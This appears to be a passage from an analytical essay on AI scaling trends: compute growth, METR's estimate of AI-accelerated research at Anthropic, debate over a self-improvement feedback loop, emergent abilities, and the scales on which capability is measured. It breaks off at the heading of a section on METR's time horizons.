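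| Budget (operations) | Compute the first developer uses for each unit the second needs to reach the same loss |
|---|---|
| 1.2 × 10²⁰ | 1 |
| 1.2 × 10²³ | about 2.3 |
| 1.2 × 10²⁶ | about 18 |

The discovery is the same in every row, but a researcher who tested it on small models would record no algorithmic progress, while one who tested it on the largest would record an 18-fold gain. The measured gain would also rise every year as budgets grew, even if nobody had a new idea. There is no single right way to divide that rise between algorithms and compute, because neither would have produced it alone.

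If spending stayed flat, effective compute would still grow nearly fivefold a year as long as algorithms kept contributing threefold growth and chips 1.6-fold. But if part of the threefold rate came from applying known methods at ever larger scales, that part would fade once the scales stopped growing. Researchers also need compute to test new algorithms, so a flat budget could slow their discovery.

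### What could slow the inputs

If spending triples every year, the cost of a training run rises from $1 billion to over $700 billion in six years. Companies can finance this growth only while revenue or investors' expectations keep up, and so far revenue has. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Benjamin Todd estimates that the combined revenue of frontier AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualised eightfold rate in early 2026. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic about tenfold, so total growth accelerated as Anthropic's share of revenue rose. Todd leaves open whether Anthropic can keep up that pace as the larger part of the total, and three more years of eightfold growth would multiply total revenue by 512.

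If spending levelled off and only chips improved, compute would grow about 1.6-fold a year. Excess loss on the refitted curve would then take 8.4 years to halve instead of 2.4, not counting better algorithms.

Electricity also limits how fast compute can grow. Lu estimates that training the largest version of Llama 3, on 16,000 chips, might have drawn 16 megawatts at its peak. If compute grew fivefold a year from there while the energy efficiency of chips doubled every two years, the power needed would rise about 3.5-fold a year and be close to 9 gigawatts after five years, the output of about nine large nuclear reactors. Developers could reduce the power needed by training for longer or finding better algorithms, and they could spread a run over several sites, but new power stations take longer to obtain than chips.

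Data could become the limit even with plenty of money and electrical power. Once new text ran out, spending more compute on larger models would reduce only the part of the excess loss due to limited model size.

Companies or governments could also slow growth on purpose. In an essay of 12 September 2026, Amodei urged the industry to "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models", as Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. In the derivation above, holding training compute constant for a year and then resuming the old growth rate would delay the rest of the curve by a year. A lasting cut in the growth rate would have a larger effect, because halving g doubles every halving time. Neither measure would stop researchers from improving the algorithms, where progress appeared to be speeding up by late 2026.

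### METR's assessment of Anthropic

AI systems now do part of the research that improves new AI systems. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. It's hard to tell how much faster this makes the research. Kwa (2026), a researcher at the AI evaluation group METR, calculated that eight times the code implies more than twice the output per researcher, provided each line is as good and as concise as before. Colleagues at METR disagreed. Narayanan doubts the whole line of inference. Many software teams already use AI to write nearly all their code, but they release products only moderately faster, with unclear benefits for users. Narayanan expects people to remain a bottleneck in the work between tasks, which is hard to specify but still essential.

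METR, a nonprofit, then tried to measure the pace of progress directly in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and how employees used AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the fullest account of the figures.

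The public estimate depends on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. METR estimated that since October 2025 the score had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Overall, METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. METR said it would not be surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3.

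METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the speedup. It tentatively guessed that AI assistance accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, with other causes more important in late 2025. METR also found that AI could not yet, on its own, make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training, though Anthropic staff described "signs of life". *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

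The confidence interval understates the uncertainty because it doesn't account for the choice of method. Other reasonable methods gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from other developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR suggested that this gap might arise because the index understates Anthropic's earlier progress, or because Anthropic tunes its models less closely to benchmarks than its rivals do. The benchmarks were also becoming saturated, with the best models already scoring near the maximum.

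Readers can't check the central conclusion. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and METR states that the company removed more than half of the evidence the team found most informative. Anthropic said it did so because the material could speed up other developers. The redactions covered estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks, which an outsider would need to judge whether the speedup will last. Before METR had reached a conclusion, Anthropic also dropped a planned check on how it divided its compute between safety and capabilities. One team member had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed their work.

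METR still had evidence from unreleased models that outsiders lacked. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) points out that someone looking only at released models could see a single jump, at Anthropic's Mythos, with no lasting change of pace. The unreleased models make that reading much harder to defend. Informed observers had not predicted the result either. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

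### Cotra's extrapolation

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) asks how much faster Anthropic's researchers must be working to produce a doubling. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the redacted evidence.

The calculation treats algorithms as only one input to progress. If algorithms and training compute contributed equally before, and compute has kept its old pace, algorithms must improve three times as fast for overall progress to double in speed. If algorithms contributed two-thirds, they must improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of two to three to allow for doubt about the size of the speedup and AI's share of it.

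Better algorithms require compute for experiments as well as labour. Cotra assumes that the two matter equally, with progress proportional to the square root of each. Without extra compute for experiments, speeding up algorithmic progress two- to threefold then takes four to nine times as much effective labour. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the labour needed to hold the new pace keeps rising. Cotra roughly estimates that the labour multiple needed now is ten, close to the 12-fold speedup that Anthropic staff had informally reported. Cotra compares this to a researcher who lives through ten days for each day that passes outside, which a company couldn't match by hiring ten times as many people.

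Cotra then supposes that the process compounds, with better models speeding up the researchers, who produce better models sooner. Cotra says that naively extending this implies superintelligence within a year. In the derivation above, the growth rate g would keep rising instead of staying constant, and excess loss would fall faster than exponentially. METR's measurement doesn't show a continuing rise, because it compares only the average pace before October 2025 with the average pace after it. A single step up to a new constant rate would fit that comparison as well as a rate that is still climbing.

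One of Anthropic's thresholds doesn't depend on the extrapolation. Under the company's safety policy, AI has "dramatically accelerated" progress when capabilities advance, or the company expects them to advance, at twice the fastest sustained earlier rate, plausibly because of automated research. Anthropic wrote in its stock-market filing that it "may imminently meet" this condition, and Cotra thinks it already has. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

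Cotra's labour estimate is sensitive to the assumption about experiments. Tadepalli (2026) argues in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* that a company whose researchers had become much faster would have strong reason to buy them more compute for experiments. METR's finding about training compute doesn't rule this out. Tadepalli uses a formula from Greenblatt in which progress in algorithms is proportional to labour to the power 0.55 and experiment compute to the power 0.45. Under that formula, tripling the rate of progress takes about 7.4 times the labour if experiment compute stays on its old trend, but only 4.2 times if the company also doubles experiment compute relative to that trend. Tadepalli concludes that AI's share of the acceleration is under 50%, not 80%.

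Some of this disagreement is about what to count. If Anthropic bought the extra compute because AI had made its researchers faster, AI is still the indirect cause. The distinction matters to a regulator because limits on experiment compute would slow the research only if the research depended on that compute.

### Naam's case against a runaway loop

Ramez Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, accepts that AI is helping to improve AI and expects very rapid progress by the standards of almost any other technology, but disputes that this feedback loop can run away. On the best data Naam could find, the feedback would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger just to sustain itself. Naam thinks that real research is harder than the benchmarks suggest and that each advance takes more resources than the last, so developers may need better AI just to maintain the present pace. Lambert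 (2026) similarly argues in *Lossy self-improvement* that self-improvement is real but doesn't lead to a sudden takeoff.

Naam also argued that the data showed no sign of runaway acceleration, while warning that forecasters repeatedly underestimate AI progress and that the question needed better data. The essay appeared on 27 September, less than six weeks before METR's report, and by then the pace at Anthropic had already picked up. But a simplified model shows that acceleration alone doesn't settle whether the loop sustains itself.

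Suppose each unit of improvement in AI speeds up research enough to produce r more units, which produce r² more, and so on. If r is less than 1, the total is 1/(1 − r) units. With steady effort from outside this feedback loop, progress is faster by that factor but doesn't keep accelerating. If r reaches 1, the total has no limit, and improvements continue even without outside effort.

A feedback loop 5 to 10 times too weak to sustain itself has an r of 0.1 to 0.2 and would make progress 11% to 25% faster, which is close to what Greenblatt had expected for the year. A speedup of 1.9 times, with AI responsible for most of it, implies an r of a little over 0.4. If METR's estimate is right and the new pace has settled, the feedback at Anthropic is well above Naam's range but less than half as strong as a self-sustaining loop needs. The estimated speedup of 1.4 times for all developers, with the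 same share due to AI, implies an r of about 0.24, only slightly above Naam's range.

In the model, r is constant, and Cotra and Naam disagree mainly about how it will change. It could rise as AI takes over the parts of research that people still do, which would support Cotra's extrapolation. It could fall as good ideas become harder to find and researchers have to wait for compute to run experiments. One year of data is too short to distinguish a lasting change of pace from a burst of easy gains, and Anthropic redacted the evidence on bottlenecks that would help most.

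## From training loss to performance on tasks

More compute lowers a model's loss, but people use models to answer questions, write code and check documents. The third premise is that lower loss brings greater ability on such tasks. This is well supported as a broad tendency, since models with lower loss usually score higher on tests. Predicting how far a particular score will rise is much harder than predicting the loss, and researchers disagree about how often it is possible.

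### Two steps from compute to score

The usual method first predicts the loss from a model's size and training data, then predicts the task score from the loss. *Signal and Noise* (2025), a paper on reducing uncertainty in tests of language models, uses the Chinchilla formula for the loss, L, and the following formula for the score, U:

U = a / (1 + e^(−k(L − L₀))) + b

This is an S-shaped curve. The constant b is the score a model would get by guessing, a is the most it can gain above that, L₀ is the loss at the midpoint, and k sets the steepness. k is negative, so the score rises as the loss falls. Researchers often measure the loss only on the text of the correct answers, so that it relates more closely to the task.

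Predicting loss from compute has a strong record. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes how OpenAI predicted GPT-4's final loss with high accuracy shortly after the training run began, using models trained with as little as a ten-thousandth of the compute.

Predicting scores from loss is less reliable, partly because of the curve's shape. Suppose guessing scores 25% on a four-option test, and the curve has its midpoint at a loss of 1.0 and a steepness of −10. A model with a loss of 1.4 would score 26%, one with 1.2 would score 34%, one with 1.0 would score 63% and one with 0.8 would score 91%. An error of 0.05 in the predicted loss would shift the predicted score by less than one percentage point at 1.4, but by nine points at 1.0. A team whose models all had losses above 1.3 would see only scores between 25% and 29%, so it could hardly tell where the midpoint was.

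*Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) traces an added difficulty in predicting multiple-choice scores to the probability that a model places on wrong answers. Suppose a model gives the correct option a probability of 30%, so its loss on that answer is 1.2. With the same loss, it gets the question right if it divides the remaining probability evenly among three wrong options, but wrong if it gives one of them 40%.

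The general training loss is an even less direct measure of task performance, because it averages over every kind of text. A model can lower it by getting better at recipes without improving at algebra. Even so, in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) found that models with the same loss got about the same scores on 12 sets of test questions, whatever their size and however long they had trained. They trained more than 30 models, from 300 million to 32 billion parameters, on the same mixture of English and Chinese text.

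Xu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Downstream Performance Scaling of LLMs*, report exceptions from work at ByteDance. On C-Eval, a Chinese exam benchmark that Du's team also used, smaller models could beat larger ones with the same training loss. On a set of school mathematics problems, models trained at a constant learning rate beat models with equal loss whose learning rate fell during training. Equal loss is therefore a fair guide to equal ability within one training recipe, but even an ordinary change to the recipe makes it unreliable.

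### Small gains per step, large gains per task

Many useful tasks have several steps, and one mistake can spoil the result. If a model gets each step right with probability p, and its mistakes are independent, it gets all n steps right with probability pⁿ.

| Accuracy per step | All 5 steps right | All 20 steps right | All 100 steps right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 33% | 1% | about 0% |
| 0.90 | 59% | 12% | 0.003% |
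| 0.95 | 77% | 36% | 0.6% |
| 0.99 | 95% | 82% | 37% |
| 0.999 | 99.5% | 98% | 90% |

When accuracy per step rises from 0.90 to 0.99, the average number of correct steps in a 20-step task rises 10%, from 18 to 19.8, but the share of tasks completed without mistakes rises from 12% to 82%. An observer who counted only tasks completed without mistakes would see little progress while accuracy per step climbed to 0.90, and rapid progress after that.

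The leap may be slow, measured in either compute or calendar time. Raising the probability of getting each step right from 0.90 to 0.99 means cutting the loss per step about tenfold, from 0.105 to 0.010. If that loss fell only as fast as the excess loss on the refitted Chinchilla curve, the cut would take about 400,000 times the compute, or eight years if compute grows fivefold a year. A faster leap requires the loss on the task's steps to fall much faster than the loss on general text, which can happen when developers train a model on that kind of task.

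Real mistakes are not independent. Some steps are much harder than others, and a model that checks its work can recover from a mistake, which raises its success rate above pⁿ. The formula approximates the shape of the curve but won't give exact success rates.

### The dispute over emergent abilities

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, called an ability emergent if smaller models lacked it and larger ones had it, and they listed dozens of examples. Models in the GPT-3 family scored close to zero on a set of arithmetic problems until they reached 13 billion parameters, when the scores rose sharply. On MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, models trained with about 10²² operations or fewer did no better than guessing, while models trained with 30 to 50 times as many did far better. Wei and colleagues argued that nobody could have predicted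 such abilities by extrapolating from the scores of small models.

One of their cases shows that a flat trend can mislead researchers about the effect of more compute. The largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance on Word in Context, a test of word meanings, and its developers suggested that the model's design or training objective might be the cause. Google then trained PaLM, a model of the same general design, with about eight times the compute, and it scored above chance.

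*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argued that most of the jumps came from the way researchers scored the answers. If a sum counts as correct only when every digit is right, the score follows the pⁿ curve above, even when the accuracy per digit improves smoothly. Schaeffer's team gave GPT-3 models arithmetic problems and counted the wrong digits instead, and the jumps turned into steady improvement. When they used many more problems, small models that had seemed to score zero were right more often than chance.

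They also examined BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks. Over 92% of the abilities that researchers had labelled emergent appeared under two scoring rules. One gives a mark only if the answer matches the target exactly, and the other only if the model ranks the correct option highest. They also produced "emergent" abilities in image-processing models, where nobody had reported any, by choosing a strict enough scoring rule.

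Wei's team had anticipated part of this. On six BIG-Bench tasks, they found that the loss on the correct answers improved while scores were still at chance. They thought scoring rules did not fully explain the jumps, because the intermediate steps of solutions also improved suddenly, and jumps appeared even on tasks that require only one choice.

Later experiments found some jumps that changing the scoring does not remove. In the models that Du and colleagues trained, scores on eight of the 12 test sets improved from the start. On the other four, which covered exams and mathematics problems, scores stayed at chance until the training loss fell below about 2.2. The threshold remained when the team rescored the two exam test sets with continuous measures, such as the probability a model gives to the correct option.

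In *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks*, Naidu, Wang and colleagues (2025) avoided the scoring question by looking at the loss itself. They trained small transformers on ten problems with known solutions, such as adding binary numbers. On six of them, the loss barely improved over a wide range of compute and then dropped steeply. During the slow period, the models were already learning useful parts of the solution, such as when to carry a digit. Deleting the carry information from a fully trained model made its loss rise sharply, which showed that the model depended on that information. Each model learned only one task, so the experiment can't show how common such drops are in a large language model. Naidu and colleagues suggest that a smooth overall loss might be the average of many abrupt changes in individual skills.

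This work settled part of the dispute by showing that a sudden rise in a score does not prove a sudden change in the model. Many of the 2022 examples no longer look sudden under finer scoring, though some abrupt changes are real. Researchers still disagree about how common such changes are in large models and how far anyone can predict them, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. *Agentic Large Language Models*, published in October 2026, also describes the suddenness as contested. The disagreement is partly about definitions. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of the field, asks whether an ability should count as emergent if it improves smoothly on a finer measure.

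All-or-nothing scoring is often right for someone who wants to use the model, because a program with one wrong line may not run. A smooth underlying measure helps that person plan only if somebody has tracked it in advance and knows what level the task requires.

### How many tasks follow a simple trend

Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, asked how often task scores follow the loss in a way that people could extrapolate. They took published results from an earlier study by Gadre and colleagues, who had trained models on several collections of text and tested them on 46 tasks. Lourie's team counted a task as predictable if its scores lay close to a straight line once they had put the loss through a simple transformation:

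score = a × e^(c × loss) + b

Only 18 of the 46 tasks, or 39%, met this standard. The team sorted the other 28 into five groups:

- inverse, where scores fell as the loss improved
- nonmonotonic, where scores changed direction along the way
- noisy, where scores improved but scattered widely
- trendless, where scores showed no pattern
- breakthrough, where scores stayed flat and then rose steeply

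Ordinary changes in the set-up could also alter a trend. To compare models trained on different text, researchers need to measure their loss on the same text. Lourie and colleagues compared models trained on two collections of web text, C4 and RedPajama, using CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation. The models and their CoQA scores stayed the same, but which collection appeared to give better scores for a given loss depended on whether the loss was measured on web text or computer code.

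The team then compared Gadre's results with those of another group that had used ten of the same tasks. On a test of common-sense questions, scores changed direction in Gadre's results but followed a clean trend in the other group's results. The other group had offered more answer options per question. On a yes-or-no reading test, the other group's results showed no trend because its models covered too narrow a range of losses. Gadre's models covered a wider range, and their results showed a trend.

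The 39% figure applies to one collection of tasks and one kind of curve, so it isn't the chance that a given ability will improve with scale. Scores on breakthrough tasks do improve, sometimes a great deal, but a straight line fits them badly. Lourie and colleagues also note that better measurement and fitting techniques might overcome some of the problems, just as better methods made training neural networks routine after it had been unreliable.

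### Simple laws under controlled conditions

A team at Apple obtained much more regular results by controlling the whole experiment. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, carried out 130 training runs with one design, one main mixture of text and models of up to 17 billion parameters. They skipped the loss and fitted task accuracy, Q, directly to training compute, C:

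−log Q = A / C^α

Accuracy on multiple-choice tests was first rescaled so that random guessing scores zero. The formula applies to models trained at a fixed ratio of 20 tokens per parameter.

To see what such a law implies, suppose that α is 0.2 and that a model now scores 50%.

| Compute relative to now | Accuracy | Gain from the last tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|
| 1/1,000 | 6% | |
| 1/100 | 18% | 11 points |
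| 1/10 | 33% | 16 points |
| 1 | 50% | 17 points |
| 10 | 65% | 15 points |
| 100 | 76% | 11 points |
| 1,000 | 84% | 8 points |

In the middle of the range, each tenfold increase in compute adds a similar number of percentage points to accuracy, so the results form a roughly straight line on a chart with a logarithmic compute axis, much as o1's did. Over the whole range, the curve is S-shaped. If compute grows exponentially, accuracy rises faster and faster at first, then steadily, then more slowly as it nears 100%.

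Krajewski's team fitted the law to their smaller runs and predicted the scores of models trained with up to 6.7 times as much compute. The predictions were off by about two percentage points on average across 12 benchmarks. The error was half a point on a set of science questions and 5.6 points on school mathematics problems.

Krajewski and colleagues also tested the two-step method on their own data. It missed by 4.4 to 4.7 points on average, compared with 1.5 points for the direct law. Sometimes the two-step curves fitted the smaller models better but predicted the larger ones worse. They attribute this to compounding, since a small error in the predicted loss can become a large error in the score.

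The team left out runs that scored less than five points above chance, and found that the law's predictions became reliable only above a certain amount of compute, which differed from task to task. When they trained models on web text alone, the law still predicted scores on general questions, but scores on code and mathematics were no better than chance. They tested only pretrained models, without the later training that turns a model into a product.

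### The best score for a given budget

Developers usually want to know how well a model can do after that later training. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) studied this using test results for about 7,000 versions of models released between 2022 and 2026. Different developers had adapted the models in different ways, so models with similar pretraining compute had very different scores. The team estimated the score that only the top 2% would exceed at each level of compute, rather than the average score.

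That upper boundary followed an S-shaped curve in the logarithm of compute. For models pretrained with 10²⁴ operations, a little under twice Chinchilla's compute, it was 83% on a test of following instructions, 54% on hard mathematics problems and 42% on graduate-level science questions. The boundary rose much more consistently for models that had later training. Without it, larger models often scored lower than smaller ones.

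The researchers then checked whether a boundary fitted to one period's models held for those released in the next. It held on four of the six benchmarks, where the share of models below it was within two percentage points of the intended 98%. On hard mathematics the boundary kept rising, so the same amount of pretraining compute produced higher scores each year. Mathematics is also one of the areas where training after pretraining made the most difference.

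This is good evidence that compute limits what developers can get out of a model with current methods, and that for some tasks the limit moves as methods improve. It is weaker evidence about much larger models, because in the tests across time the team predicted the performance of newer models only within the range of compute they had already fitted.

### Why the results are compatible

Lourie's team found irregular trends on most tasks, while the Apple team predicted scores on a dozen benchmarks to within a few points. Much of this difference comes from how they designed their experiments. The Apple team held the recipe fixed, dropped results near chance and extended the curve less than sevenfold. Lourie's team combined models trained on different text and included tasks that were too hard for the small models. The two teams also expected different curve shapes. Lourie's team counts a task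 as irregular if performance stays flat and then climbs, but the Apple team's S-shaped law can fit such a task well once the climb has begun.

Gadre's study found that the error averaged over many tasks follows the loss closely, as Krajewski and colleagues note. Lourie's team looked at each task in the same study separately and found irregular trends. These findings are compatible because the ups and downs of individual tasks partly cancel out in the average. A forecast that models will do better on tests in general is therefore much safer than a forecast that they will pass a particular test by a particular date.

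Performance on irregular tasks can sometimes be predicted too. Xu and colleagues grouped test questions by how smaller models' success on them changed with size. They set aside the groups with no dependable trend, predicted scores on the rest, and used those predictions to estimate the full score. For a model with 70 billion parameters, the average error over eight benchmarks was 1.55%. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) trains a neural network to predict how scores will develop, instead of using a fixed formula. Its average error on 66 tasks was 1.99%, compared with 3.56% for S-shaped curves fitted to the loss. These results suggest that task scores contain more regularity than any single formula captures.

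Researchers know less about tasks where the model has to write its own answer, such as a proof or a program. In *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations* (2025), the exponent linking success on such tasks to pretraining compute was about 0.12 with one attempt per problem and about 0.33 with 100 attempts. The same models can therefore seem to gain slowly or quickly from extra compute, depending on how many attempts the tester allows.

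### GPT-4.5

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that scaling laws predict technical measures, not value to users, so real-world performance and economic returns may not rise smoothly with compute. Its example is GPT-4.5, a very large model that OpenAI released in February 2025. The model improved on its predecessors by about as much as scaling laws implied, but OpenAI later discontinued it.

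Cost was an obvious problem for GPT-4.5. Fortune (2025) reported at the launch that OpenAI was charging 15 to 30 times as much for it as for GPT-4o. It also reported that the model was so expensive to run that OpenAI was unsure whether to keep offering it to outside developers. In April OpenAI told developers that it would withdraw GPT-4.5 from its API on 14 July and recommended the newer GPT-4.1 instead. In a 2025 thread about the withdrawal on OpenAI's developer forum, one user wrote that GPT-4.1 was far behind GPT-4.5 in their own tests. Another was sorry to see GPT-4.5 go but had already hesitated to use it because of the cost.

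OpenAI had also found a more efficient way to improve its models. Bob McGrew, the company's former chief research officer, pointed out that o1, which reasons at length before answering, beat GPT-4.5 on most problems. In Axios' *OpenAI's GPT-4.5 could be the last of its kind* (2025), he concluded that pretraining "isn't the optimal place to spend compute in 2025", but added that it wasn't dead.

GPT-5, released that August, supports this account. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5, yet GPT-5 did better on many useful tasks, including coding. By Epoch's rough figures, developers using the new methods of training models to reason could match the performance of a model with $200 million of pretraining while spending only $20 million. Epoch expected developers to return to larger training runs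 once they had scaled up these methods.

GPT-4.5 shows that a model can improve as much as the scaling law predicts and still be a poor product, if the improvement costs too much or another method yields a larger improvement for the same money. It is therefore not evidence that the scaling law failed.

### A code-test forecast that better methods overtook

Ability can also exceed what the scaling curve predicts. In *Scaling AI*, a report for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Lohn (2023) took OpenAI's published results for the GPT-4 family on a test of programming problems, converted compute into dollars by assuming that GPT-4 cost $100 million to train, and extended the trend.

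| Training cost | Share of programs that work |
|---|---|
| $10 million | 64% |
| $100 million | 74% |
| $1 billion | about 80% |
| $1 trillion | just over 91% |

On this curve, cutting the failure rate from 26% to 9% takes 10,000 times the money. But when Lohn wrote, the record success rate on the test was already 94.4%, held by a system that ran on GPT-4 itself, adapted to do better on programming problems. Its developers had beaten the score the trend predicted for a trillion-dollar model by finding a better way to use an existing one.

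Lohn's calculation may well have been right for one family of models used in one way. The formula did not account for better ways of using them. Lohn expected that combining such methods with a larger model would bring further gains, so the extra training would still have been useful. But anyone who had read the curve as a limit on what AI could do for programmers would have set the limit too low. A slowdown in pretraining need not slow progress in what people can get models to do.

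## What it means to say that capability grows exponentially

The fourth premise is that ability grows exponentially on a meaningful scale. Exponential growth is repeated multiplication, so the claim makes sense only for a quantity whose ratios mean something. Test scores, index points and hours differ in whether their ratios do. Growth across the same series of models can appear as an exponential, a straight line or a curve that flattens out, depending on which measure is plotted.

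### Scales and their zeros

A ratio scale has a true zero, so ten kilograms is twice five kilograms, and the ratio is the same in any unit of mass. An interval scale has equal steps, but its zero is a convention, so ratios between its values depend on where zero is placed. A rise from 10°C to 20°C doubles the Celsius reading but increases the Fahrenheit reading by 36%, from 50 to 68. On the Kelvin scale, which starts at absolute zero, the increase is about 3.5%. An ordinal scale gives only an order, like the Mohs scale of hardness that Brock compared with intelligence.

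We can say that a quantity doubled only if we measure it on a ratio scale. On an interval scale, we can still compare gains, and might find that each year's gain was twice the last. On an ordinal scale, we can't compare the sizes of gains, because only the order is meaningful, and stretching or squeezing parts of the scale doesn't change it. In *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, Gregory Lewis (2026) applies these distinctions to AI and concludes that every current measure ranks models reasonably well but none shows how much better one model is than another.

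### One set of models, three trends

Suppose a company releases a model every two years, and each model has half the excess loss of the previous one on the correct answers to a set of questions. Each question has one right answer, so the lowest possible loss is zero. The first model's excess loss is 1. The typical probability a model gives the right answer is then e^(−excess loss), which can serve as a percentage score.

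| Year | Excess loss | One divided by excess loss | Negative logarithm (base 2) of excess loss | Percentage score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 37% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 1 | 61% |
| 4 | 0.25 | 4 | 2 | 78% |
| 6 | 0.125 | 8 | 3 | 88% |
| 8 | 0.063 | 16 | 4 | 94% |
| 10 | 0.031 | 32 | 5 | 97% |

The reciprocal doubles with every release, so it grows exponentially. The negative logarithm rises by one each time, so it grows linearly. The percentage score gains 24 points, then 17, 10, 6 and 3, so it levels off. More precise measurements of the loss would not show which column represents ability, because every column contains the same information.

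The zero in the logarithm column depends on the unit of loss, so whether a value in that column doubles depends on the unit too. The loss here is measured with natural logarithms. If the company measured it in bits, using base-2 logarithms, the values for years 2 and 4 would be 0.47 and 1.47 instead of 1 and 2. The step between them would still be one, but the later value would be about three times the earlier one instead of twice. The reciprocals would change to 1.39 and 2.77, but the later one would still be double the earlier, because that ratio doesn't depend on the unit.

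### Benchmark accuracy

A benchmark score is usually the share of questions that a model gets right, so it can't exceed 100%. A score of 10% that doubled every year would reach that limit in a little over three years. When gains shrink near 100%, the models may still be improving as fast as before, with too few hard questions left on the test to measure the improvement.

The choice of zero point is also a problem, because it changes the ratio between scores. Epoch AI rescales multiple-choice tests so that random guessing scores zero, according to its list of included benchmarks. With four options per question, raw scores of 40% and 70% become 20% and 60%. The better model's score rises from 1.75 times the other's to three times, although both models' answers are unchanged.

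The spacing between scores on a benchmark depends on which questions its designers chose. In *AI benchmarking has a y axis problem*, Lizka Vaintrob gives the example of FrontierMath, a set of 300 hard mathematics problems. A model that solves 60 more problems than its predecessor gains 20 points, whether it has become much better at mathematics or has picked up one technique that works on 60 similar problems.

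Converting the percentage of correct answers to odds removes the ceiling at 100%. A model that moves from 33% to 50%, then to 67% and 80%, doubles its odds of a correct answer each time. This is a proper ratio scale, but only for the odds of success on those questions. As Lewis points out, if one model beats another in 99.9% of programming contests, its odds of winning are about a thousand to one, but this doesn't show that it is a thousand times better at programming. Chess players can equate skill with winning because winning is the aim of the game, but most work has no comparable final score.

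### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Single benchmarks soon become too easy, so a chart of one benchmark covers only a few years. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many of them. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula that links a model's capability, C, to its expected score on a benchmark:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is its slope, which determines how quickly scores rise as capability increases. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. Epoch estimates all the values together from a large table of results in which most models have scores for only some benchmarks. Two models can be compared even if they share no benchmark, as long as other models' scores link the benchmarks they were tested on.

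Many sets of numbers would fit the results equally well, because the predictions don't change if you add ten to every capability and difficulty, or if you double them all and halve every slope. Epoch fixes the scale by assigning 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to GPT-5. Lewis notes that an earlier version put GPT-5 at 2.7. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) builds a similar index with GPT-4o at zero. If ratios of scores measured relative capability, every better model on that index would be infinitely many times as capable as GPT-4o. A score of 150 doesn't mean that GPT-5 is 15% more capable than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Epoch AI's *FAQ* states that absolute values of the index are meaningless by themselves.

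Epoch intends the steps on its index to be equal, so that a rise from 100 to 110 is as impressive as one from 140 to 150. On this reading, the index is an interval scale. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain et al., 2025), which introduced the method, found that estimated capability rose linearly over time, even though the calculation uses neither dates nor compute.

How much a ten-point gain multiplies a model's odds of success depends on the benchmark, so the odds don't give a single ratio for the gain. Epoch's methodology compares two benchmarks of equal difficulty, WeirdML with a slope of 0.08 and ARC-AGI with a slope of 0.21. A ten-point gain multiplies the odds by about 2.2 on WeirdML and about 8 on ARC-AGI.

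Even the equal steps depend on an assumed S-shaped formula, which determines how many points of capability separate a score of 27% from one of 88%. The benchmark results provide little evidence for choosing this formula. Lewis cites a comparison in which a clipped straight line fitted them about as well. Benchmark designers also write new tests to separate the best current models, so the spacing partly reflects what they decided to test. By the original paper's estimate, GPT-5 may have improved on GPT-4 by twice as much as GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3, though many people had found the earlier jump more impressive. There is no measure of capability independent of the statistical model that could settle which jump was larger.

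### How METR measures a time horizon

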